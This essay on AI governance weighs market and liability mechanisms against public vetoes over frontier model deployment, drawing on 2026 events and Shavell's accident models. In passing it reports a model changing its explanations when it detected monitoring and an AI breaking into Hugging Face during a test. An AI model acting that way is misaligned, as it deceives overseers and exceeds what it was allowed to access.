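# Private versus public governance of risky AI development: who should bear the risk and who should decide deployment

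## Who pays for AI harm and who decides on deployment

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, must regularly decide whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company that built it or by releasing it to others. If the company judges wrongly, some of the harm may reach people who never bought the model and had no say in its release. One school of thought, market governance, would leave the decision to companies and rely on customers, investors, insurers, lawsuits and reputation to keep them careful. Another would give an appointed public body the power to refuse. The two schools disagree about who should pay when a deployment causes harm and, separately, about who should be able to block it.

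Both questions came up in June 2026. On 9 June the San Francisco developer Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, a model strong in cybersecurity that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, but it had more safeguards for general use. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from both models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bar covered the company's own foreign employees and that the company switched both models off for all customers to comply.

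Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon had told them of one, and they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to the sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already public, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. The government relaxed its controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised in return to show federal authorities its future frontier models before release.

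Anthropic needed nobody's permission for the launch on 9 June. It had invited the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand, but no law made the launch depend on what they found. Three days after the launch, a government department used its export powers to stop it.

It is harder to say who would have paid for harm, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had caused any. Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the suspension itself. If an attacker had used the model to cripple a bank, the bank could have sued Anthropic, but it would have recovered no more than Anthropic's assets and insurance allowed. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and that the entire insurance industry might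 lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Losses that neither a developer nor its insurers can cover stay with the victims or pass to taxpayers. A prospectus is written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written at such length about risks to its shareholders but little about risks to everyone else.

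The party that decides on deployment, whether a company or the government, may not be the one that pays for harm. Later in June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US administration's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be approving access "customer by customer". The arrangement did not move the duty to pay for harm from OpenAI to the government. The table below pairs real decisions with hypothetical harms.

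| | Private payer (the developer, its investors and insurers) | Public payer (taxpayers, or victims whom nobody compensates) |
|---|---|---|
| **Private decider** | Anthropic launches Fable 5 on its own judgement. The model ruins a customer's software and Anthropic pays for the repair. | Anthropic launches Fable 5 on its own judgement. Attackers use it to do more damage than Anthropic and its insurers can pay for. |
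| **Public decider** | US officials approve each early customer of GPT-5.6. One of those customers suffers a loss and OpenAI pays. | US officials let federal agencies and over 100 companies use Mythos 5 again. Misuse causes losses beyond Anthropic's means. |

Law and politics determine who decides on a deployment. Who pays depends largely on how much harm there is and how rich the developer is, so the same launch can shift from private to public payment without anyone having chosen that. A developer that decides while the public pays has a reason to take too much risk, since it keeps the profit and others bear part of the loss. Officials who decide at a company's expense are instead likely to be too cautious, because they lose no revenue when they block a model and may be blamed if they let a bad one through. Anthropic made a related complaint in June, saying that a government that recalled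 models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

Making whoever decides on deployment pay in full for the harm would correct both distortions, but it would not settle who ought to decide. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* identifies two deficits. Governments lack the technical knowledge held by AI companies, much of which is proprietary. Companies lack the democratic standing to decide how much risk a society should accept in exchange for innovation. That is a question of values, and a developer that answers it is deciding for everyone else, even if it could compensate every victim.

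### Tools for making companies pay and for stopping them

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for what an AI project is worth to an investor:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value. X is the project's financial return, E(X) is the average return over all possible outcomes, σ(X) is how widely returns vary around that average, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. The calculation includes harm to outsiders only if someone adds it. A more cautious investor, with a higher λ, values the project less because their own returns may vary, but still ignores harm to outsiders.

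In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to outsiders, for an expected harm of $5 billion. The release would be a net loss to society unless users gained at least $3 billion more from the model than they paid for it. If the developer were legally liable for all the harm but owned only $1 trillion, its expected loss would be $1 billion, and it would still expect to come out $1 billion ahead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. It therefore has no financial reason to consider harm beyond what its assets could cover.

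One AI developer's accident can also harm its competitors, even careful ones. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is the oldest way to make those who cause such costs bear them. Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the developer caused the harm. In a negligence case over Fable 5, Anthropic could have cited its thousands of hours of testing as evidence of reasonable care. Under strict liability, that testing would have been no defence, though it might have prevented the accident. Hadfield and Freedman note that AI developers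 already have a duty of reasonable care, and that plaintiffs have begun suing them over chatbots and self-harm.

Insurance moves part of a developer's liability to an insurer in return for a premium. The insurer can also change how its clients behave by charging careful ones less and refusing to cover careless ones. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property owners in disaster-prone areas, who install new roofs to lower their premiums. But an insurer cannot price AI coverage until it knows who will be liable to whom and for what, and Hadfield and Freedman point out that only governments can set those rules.

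An audit is an outsider's examination of a company or its products. Auditors do not compensate anyone, and their findings stop a deployment only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator acts on them. A licence is a permission that an authority can refuse or revoke, and the authority can license each model, each developer, or the auditors. Hadfield and Freedman want governments to license the auditors. In their scheme, the state sets the outcomes, for example on biological risk or child safety, and competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) design and run the tests. A bill in Ohio would give developers a legal reason to submit to these tests by presuming that a developer with an IVO's verification had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

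Liability applies after harm, when courts can examine what happened instead of predicting it. It fails if the victim cannot trace the cause, the company cannot pay, or no sum of money would restore what the victim lost. Licensing applies before harm and can prevent an irreversible mistake, but the decision has to be made on limited evidence. The June order, a recall three days after launch, fell between the two.

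Supporters of advance control disagree about when it should happen. An article in Just Security proposes that regulators step in only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available, so that they never interfere with training and testing. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that release is a poor checkpoint because companies under commercial pressure will rush whatever has to happen before it, and because staff can misuse an unreleased model or let it leak. She would have assessors examine each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Her proposal better fits the wider meaning of deployment, which includes models that a company uses only internally.

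### Appointed bodies and today's deciders

Here, an appointed body is a board, agency or commission whose members are appointed rather than elected, and which can approve or block a deployment. The second condition excludes many bodies, including the AI Safety and Security Board that the US Department of Homeland Security had in 2024. That board had ten AI companies on it but could only advise, a limit that *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) criticizes.

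Appointed bodies can also be private. A company's board of directors qualifies if it can overrule management on a release. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors to the company's board. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. Electing directors gives the trustees influence over who decides, but not a veto on a particular model. The board committees that six technology companies promised the White House in 2026 are even further from having a veto, because their task of reviewing compliance is closer to auditing than to control. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company aims to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord, and agreed to hire an external auditor a month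 before that. Another weakness of private appointed bodies is that the company they oversee usually defined their powers.

For now, developers make most deployment decisions. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Center for AI Policy wrote in 2024 that "Nobody else has a veto", but the Fable 5 order means this is no longer true in the United States. The ordinary federal arrangement is still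 weaker than that order. A June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government access to models, the Miami Herald reported. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires companies to report how they reduce the risk of catastrophe but does not require them to hold a model back. Abroad, the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to seek the restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model, and China requires a security assessment before many public chatbots launch. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation but has no power to block them.

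### Three classes of harm

Neither question has a single answer for all harm, because different victims have different means of making a company listen.

*Harm to customers* falls on the people and firms that buy or use a model. They have a contract, can switch suppliers, and usually know what went wrong and which product caused it. Developers respond to this pressure. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep sales up. But customers press for their own interests, which can conflict with other people's safety. Many Fable 5 users complained that its safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic admitted that keeping their data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks was losing it goodwill, though both measures partly protected people other than customers.

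*Catastrophic harm* to outsiders is harm too large for the responsible company and its insurers to pay for. A biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack on many institutions at once could cause it. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November 2026, according to KTVU, so it could easily pay for a billion-dollar accident. Liability can therefore work reasonably well for some harms that the law counts as catastrophic.

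*Diffuse harm*, such as misinformation or lost work, is large in total but either small for each victim or hard to trace to one cause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's prospectus, which warned of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies brought. A clerk who loses a job after many employers adopt many models has nobody obvious to sue, and so would struggle to bring a claim even if the developers could pay.

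Some cases fit none of these. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it could identify OpenAI as responsible, and OpenAI had money to pay. When seeking compensation, such a victim is in a similar position to a customer.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic models can show when a profit-seeking developer would take the right amount of care and which assumption the result depends on, but not whether that assumption holds for AI companies. Share prices provide part of that evidence, since they show how much investors mark a company down after it causes harm, and whether they do so when the victims are outsiders rather than customers. Insurers' coverage and exclusions indicate which AI risks they believe they can price. Lawsuits show who actually pays, at least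 for harms that reach court.

The best-controlled evidence on who should decide deployment comes from field experiments outside AI, in which researchers change how auditors are chosen and paid, then check their reports against the facts. The history of other industries covers longer periods and larger failures, but public and private control have seldom operated side by side under the same conditions. Decisions about AI systems are the most direct evidence, but also the scarcest. They can be used to establish who has held back a model, on what grounds and how quickly. It is much harder to establish whether holding it back prevented any harm, because nobody observes what the model would have done.

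## The case for leaving deployment to companies and markets

Advocates of market governance argue that companies under pressure from customers, investors and courts will make fewer serious mistakes about deployment than a public body with the power to block it. Few of them claim that AI is harmless. They offer several separate arguments for their view, and each has a direct reply.

### What developers know and stand to lose

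A developer has trained the model, run the internal tests and kept records of how people use it, while a public body has to ask for this information. Supporters of leaving deployment to companies can point to the Fable 5 order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic in an open letter, agreeing that other models could already do the same work. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders while doing little to hinder attackers.

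Developers also stand to lose from a disaster, which could drive away their customers and funding and possibly put them out of business. *Radical Optionality*, an essay in favour of building governments' capacity to oversee AI, accepts that developers have strong reasons to avoid catastrophic failure.

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) gives two reasons to doubt that these incentives are enough. Leading developers are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Fear of losing to a rival gives a company reason to release early, even if it would otherwise wait for fear of disaster.

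The developer's greater knowledge is also a reason for suspicion, because the developer can choose what to reveal. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable practices in machine-learning research that misrepresent what a system can do but fall short of outright misconduct. Even an honest developer may not know enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases on one internal test, down from 18.8% for its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model changed its explanations when it detected that it was being monitored. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing both results, but if it had disclosed only the first, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

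### Rules that follow experience

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people. Prices combine that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, applied this to AI in his essay *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*. Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, quotes him as writing that planners "never have the kind of information that prices convey". A board deciding whether to deploy a model would have to guess its value to a hospital, a bank's security team and a student, whereas customers show what the model is worth to them by paying for it.

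However, prices reflect what buyers and sellers care about and leave out harm to everyone else. Hayek's argument also partly applies to the developer, whose staff cannot foresee every use of a model either. But the developer has customers who correct its mistakes and rivals who can decide differently. This supports releasing a model in stages, to growing groups of users, better than it supports releasing it to everyone at once.

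Cochrane's main argument is that the effects of new technologies are hard to foresee. He writes that nobody correctly predicted the social and political effects of movable type, the steam engine or the internet. Safety rules for cars and aircraft came with experience, and he doubts that a regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process".

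The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also thinks new technology disrupts complex social relations in unforeseen ways, but he concludes that society should pay more attention early on and not leave entrepreneurs to safeguard its institutions. Cochrane's answer, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, is that political and regulatory institutions cannot do anything about the consequences if they are unforeseeable.

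He also argues that delay does harm. On a 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said that vague fears had shut off nuclear power for a generation, leaving the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. He added that opponents of genetically modified food were trying to keep vitamin-A-enhanced rice from children in developing countries.

This history is selective. Cochrane lists technologies that governments did great damage by holding back, but not asbestos or leaded petrol, which spread for decades before governments adequately regulated them. Early aircraft accidents mostly killed the people on board, a few at a time, so designers could learn from each crash. That method fails if the first accident is enormous or irreversible. One of Cochrane's own examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he believes an engineered virus almost certainly caused.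 He thinks the thing to regulate was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute the pandemic's origin, but if he is right, millions of people died because governments waited for experience before regulating that research adequately. *Radical Optionality* adds that institutions able to govern very powerful AI take years to build, so a government that waits for the harm will not have them in time.

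Another argument is that officials are too cautious because they fear blame for harmful products but hear no complaints about useful ones they block, since people who never received a product do not know what they missed. Sooran calls the result a "maniacal focus on the downside", and critics often cite the US drug regulator as an example. The bias is plausible, but it probably affects approval before release more than recalls. People already using Fable 5 noticed when they lost it, and the government soon relented. If officials had blocked it before launch, few outsiders would have known what to complain about.

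### Capture by established companies

Capture occurs when an industry gains control over its regulator and uses the rules against competitors. Cochrane argues that regulation usually ends up this way, drawing on the economists George Stigler and James Buchanan and on studies of telephones, airlines and railways. Marc Andreessen makes the same argument about AI in an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He compares supporters of AI regulation to two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s: "Baptists", who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who made money selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lawmakers presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

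Large AI developers have a motive to stop newcomers from building on their ideas. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that a company that spends $100 billion on a model owns something that loses half its value in about six months. In 2026 critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors, after both had warned US policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious". Von Thun and Loke also both believe that the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

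A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a commercial motive. Andreessen also has one, since his firm invests in AI companies that regulation could slow down. His banking example shows the size of banks but not whether the law made them less likely to fail. Von Thun favours legal obligations like those in the EU's AI Act, together with stronger competition rules, and does not conclude that developers should decide for themselves.

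Private control can also protect large companies. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that the US military's purchasing standards deter smaller suppliers, and that tripling a start-up's compliance costs could turn a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. The start-up bears that cost whether a regulator, an insurer or a customer demands the paperwork. Private certifiers are also open to capture, because those paid by developers have a reason to please them.

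### The power to block as a political weapon

Cochrane's essay argues that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy," a thesis quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. He expects any body that approves models to become a censor, because chatbots are a means of communication. He predicts that an official checking a chatbot's safety would first ask it who really won the 2020 election.

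Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. Anthropic had told the US government that its models could not safely be used for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of citizens. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Grossi (2026) argues in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* that these actions punished Anthropic for protected speech. Grossi filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, so she is not a neutral observer.

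After the Fable 5 order in June, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argued that singling out Anthropic's models was an arbitrary use of power. The Atlantic Council objected that the public had never seen the criteria for the order and that the government had negotiated the order's end in private. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

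All this happened without an AI licensing body. Officials instead used a procurement label and export controls, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls "ad hoc legal contortions". Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counters that a government veto over models is already the status quo, so Congress should establish independent vetting. War on the Rocks published a similar case for a review agency created by statute. Even Londoño, who writes for Cato, argued in July in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

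Companies could enforce published criteria and a right of appeal in court, though a future administration could still use a permanent agency for its own ends. Grossi wants judges to require clear authorisation from Congress and, where retaliation looks likely, to make the government prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the US Constitution already significantly constrains licensing models. The danger of abuse is therefore a stronger argument against open-ended executive power than against a body with narrow powers and judicial oversight.

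### How much regulation these authors accept

Andreessen would add almost no new law. Hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, he argues, so governments should prosecute them and use AI to prevent them. If someone identifies a harmful use that is still legal, lawmakers can ban it. But prosecution deters only people who expect to be caught, and it does little to prevent accidents.

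Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advocates permissionless innovation, under which people may try out new technologies by default and anyone who wants to stop them must make the case. *Radical Optionality* describes his approach as existing law plus soft law, meaning standards and guidelines without legal force. In the institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (August 2026), Thierer and two others discuss whether existing law and liability could handle AI harms without giving governments broad authority over releases. The problem with this default is that critics must prove a model is dangerous when they may never have examined it.

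Cochrane and his colleagues at Cato are more open to new rules. Cochrane would accept regulation if its supporters documented a market failure and showed how the rule would fix it. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) would confine new governance to clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Londoño largely welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), and in November called for light-touch legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

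Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want much more public action but still oppose broad government control over releases. They set out their position in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An intervention is extraordinary, in their sense, to the extent that it does any of these things:

- restricts activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated it
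- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency or executive powers.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor object to blocking models mainly because a block would be hard to enforce. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously expensive but was at least partly enforceable, because weapons require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted more than a short delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and the executive later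 rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

They would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. That includes rewarding people who report software flaws, testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. They also support transparency and auditing requirements, and think voluntary testing before deployment could give defenders time to prepare.

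But resilience requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this. If hospitals remain poorly defended, even a few months' delay could be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between toolmakers and wrongdoers also fits some cases badly. There was no malicious user to blame when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

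### Four market mechanisms and the information they need

Without a public veto, something else has to deter companies from being careless. Moreira Tomei and colleagues examine four mechanisms that could do so and recommend using them alongside regulation. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

| Mechanism | Pressure on the developer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Higher premiums, exclusions or refusal of cover | How often systems fail, how much failures cost, who is liable, and how many clients rely on the same model |
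| Auditing | Loss of trust after a bad report | Access to systems and records, and a standard to judge them by |
| Procurement | Loss of contracts with large buyers | Comparable measures of safety and reliability |
| Investor due diligence | Less capital, or capital on worse terms | Legal exposure, technical risks, security practices and likely returns |

When many of an insurer's clients use the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from many of them at once. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds, which transfer losses from insurers to investors when a defined disaster occurs, could eventually absorb some of that risk.

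Their example of auditing is Zoom, which hired outside security firms and improved its encryption after coming under scrutiny during the pandemic. The people at risk were mostly Zoom's own users, who could switch to a competitor. For procurement, they cite the Apollo programme, in which NASA's strict requirements made suppliers' technology more reliable. But NASA is a government agency, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can abuse its buying power much as it could abuse licensing power.

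Moreira Tomei and colleagues use BP's 2010 oil spill as an example of due diligence. The spill cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more about its risks and improve its safety procedures. But investors applied that pressure after the spill, so the case is better evidence that they punish disasters than that they prevent them.

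All four mechanisms rely on information that developers hold. Moreira Tomei and colleagues model the effect of missing information on an investor's dislike of uncertainty, λ:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s · I)

λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty, and λ₀ is its level when the investor knows as much as the company. I is the gap between what the two know, and s measures how the investor reacts to that gap. If I is 1, λ is about 65% higher than λ₀ when s is 0.5 and about 39% lower when s is −0.5. Secrecy could therefore leave a safe project underfunded if s is positive, or draw too much money into a dangerous one if s is negative. Moreira Tomei and colleagues expect investors to become less cautious when AI is fashionable.

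Their remedy is standardised disclosure. Developers would report where their training data came from, how much computing power they devote to safety work each quarter, and the results of deliberate attempts to make their models fail. In environmental investing, inconsistent measures have let companies advertise superficial improvements as real ones, and AI developers could do the same with safety. A developer also has little reason to publish bad results while its rivals keep theirs private, so these mechanisms may need a legal duty to disclose to work well.

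### Premises that evidence can test

The case for leaving deployment to companies and markets depends on these factual claims:

1. Developers judge the dangers of their own models better than outsiders do, and they report what they find. Outside testers would disprove this if they regularly found serious dangers that developers had missed or left out.
2. Harming outsiders costs a developer enough to change its behaviour. This is doubtful if investors mark companies down mainly for harming customers.
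3. Developers and their insurers can pay for the harms at issue. Their assets and insurance limits can be compared with plausible losses.
4. The first serious harms will be small, traceable and repairable enough for courts and lawmakers to learn from them. One irreversible disaster would be enough to refute this.
5. Private auditors report bad news about the companies that pay them. This would be in doubt if reports became more accurate once someone else paid the auditors.
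6. Public bodies make costlier mistakes than companies do. Signs of this would include long delays to safe products, fewer new competitors after licensing begins, and refusals aimed at the government's critics.
7. Competitors soon match any model that a government blocks, so blocking it brings little safety. A widening gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones would weaken this claim.

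## Economic models of harm to outsiders and of liability

A developer could fully understand the dangers of its AI model and still spend too little on safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists use a standard model of accidents to work out how large this shortfall is and when liability would remove it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the model for accidents between strangers, such as a driver and a pedestrian, and then extends it to companies.

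### The accident model

Let x be the amount a company spends on care, which means any precaution that makes an accident less likely. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the expected harm, so the best level of care is the x that minimises

x + p(x) · h

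At that level, one more dollar of care lowers expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x) · h = 1.

A company that never paid for harm to outsiders would minimise x alone and take no care. Strict liability makes it pay h after every accident it causes, so its expected cost becomes x + p(x) · h and it picks the level of care that is best for society. Negligence leads to the same result if courts require exactly that level of care, because the company avoids all liability by meeting the standard. J. P. Brown proved both results in 1973.

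Courts need less information under strict liability than under negligence, because they do not have to work out the best level of care. Negligence also permits too much of a dangerous activity, since a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. An AI developer that met the standard would have no financial reason to release fewer models or to release them to fewer people.

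Liability matters less when the victims are customers. If buyers can see how risky each company's product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, which is enough to make companies take the right amount of care. But if buyers know only the average risk across the industry, no company can charge more for being careful, and without liability none will take care. Outsiders don't buy the product, so they cannot apply this pressure however much they know about the risk.

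### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

These results assume that the company can pay. If its assets, w, are less than h, the most it can lose in an accident is w. It then minimises

x + p(x) · w

and stops spending when −p′(x) · w = 1, which happens at a lower level of care than society would want. This is how the judgment-proof problem appears in the model.

In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $1.5 trillion is about to deploy a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Spending $20 billion on precautions would cut that chance to 0.5%.

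| | No extra care | $20 billion of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Total expected cost to society | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| Company's expected payment for harm | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Total expected cost to the company | $15 billion | $27.5 billion |

Spending $20 billion on care to halve the risk saves society $50 billion in expected harm but saves the company only $7.5 billion, so the company does not spend it. The spending would pay off for the company only if it had at least $4 trillion to lose. If each further $20 billion halved the risk again, the socially optimal spending would be about $36 billion, but this company would still spend nothing.

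A negligence rule would do somewhat better here, provided courts knew to require the $20 billion of care. By complying, the company would escape liability and save the whole $15 billion it otherwise expected to pay. That is still less than the care would cost, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would rather be negligent, but one worth more than $2 trillion would comply. Shavell finds more generally that, under negligence, limited assets weaken care only once they fall well below the harm.

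The example counts only money. Executives who believed the 1% figure would also fear for their own lives and reputations, and some would spend the $20 billion anyway. Other executives might not believe the figure.

### Why the people at risk cannot bargain with the developer

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could solve the problem of harm to outsiders without special laws if they could bargain freely. Shavell gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of harm to a neighbour, which a $100 filter would prevent. If the neighbour pays the factory between $100 and $1,000 to install the filter, both are better off.

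The precautions would cost the hypothetical developer $20 billion and save it $7.5 billion, so it would lose $12.5 billion by taking them. Covering that loss would take about $1.56 from each of eight billion people. Each would avoid about $5.30 in uncompensated expected harm, so a bargain exists that would benefit everyone.

To reach this bargain, people would have to know about the risk, identify the company, agree on how likely the disaster was, divide the cost and enforce the contract. Shavell lists several reasons why bargaining fails, most of which apply here. Large groups of victims struggle to organise, often do not know in advance who will harm them, and may not know that they are in danger at all. Talks can also collapse because one side knows more than the other. Each person also has a reason not to pay, because they would be just as safe if everyone else did. People not yet born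 could not take part. Governments could negotiate for their citizens, but a government that collects $1.56 from everybody and decides which precautions to buy is already taxing people and setting safety policy.

### Shavell's four tests for liability and regulation

If bargaining fails, the law has to control the risk, through liability after the harm or regulation before it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

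Liability works better when private parties know more about the risk than officials do, because it lets those parties choose the precautions. Frontier developers know their models better than any agency does. But a government may know more about the people who would misuse a model, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the case for regulation is strongest if the developers do not know what they are doing and the regulator does. Weil, a law professor, doubted that Congress knew better than the developers.

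Ability to pay favours liability for a billion-dollar accident, which a leading developer can afford, and regulation for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

A company may also escape a lawsuit. Victims of an engineered virus, for example, might never learn which model helped design it. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If an attacker was equally likely to have used any of three companies' models, each company has a one-third chance of being responsible, so none pays. Under proportional liability, which some courts have adopted, each would pay a third of the damages. The possibility of escaping a lawsuit therefore favours regulation for untraceable misuse and for diffuse harm, over which few victims would find it worth suing.

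Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, since courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check companies that may never cause any. Shavell (2012) showed in a simplified model that this gives negligence an inherent cost advantage in enforcement. The advantage is probably small for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an agency would have few to examine, and a lawsuit with millions of claimants would be very expensive.

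Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment also need direct regulation. Harm to an AI developer's business customers is mostly like an ordinary accident, but catastrophic harm is like an environmental hazard because the developer could not pay for it and victims might not be able to prove who caused it.

Governments can also use both methods at once. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company subject to liability minimises

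x + p(x) · q · min{h, w}

where q is the chance that victims sue and min{h, w} is whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets. If q were 50% in the worked example, the $20 billion of care would save the company only $3.75 billion. The regulator in this model cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The standard fits a company of average risk, which means that safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

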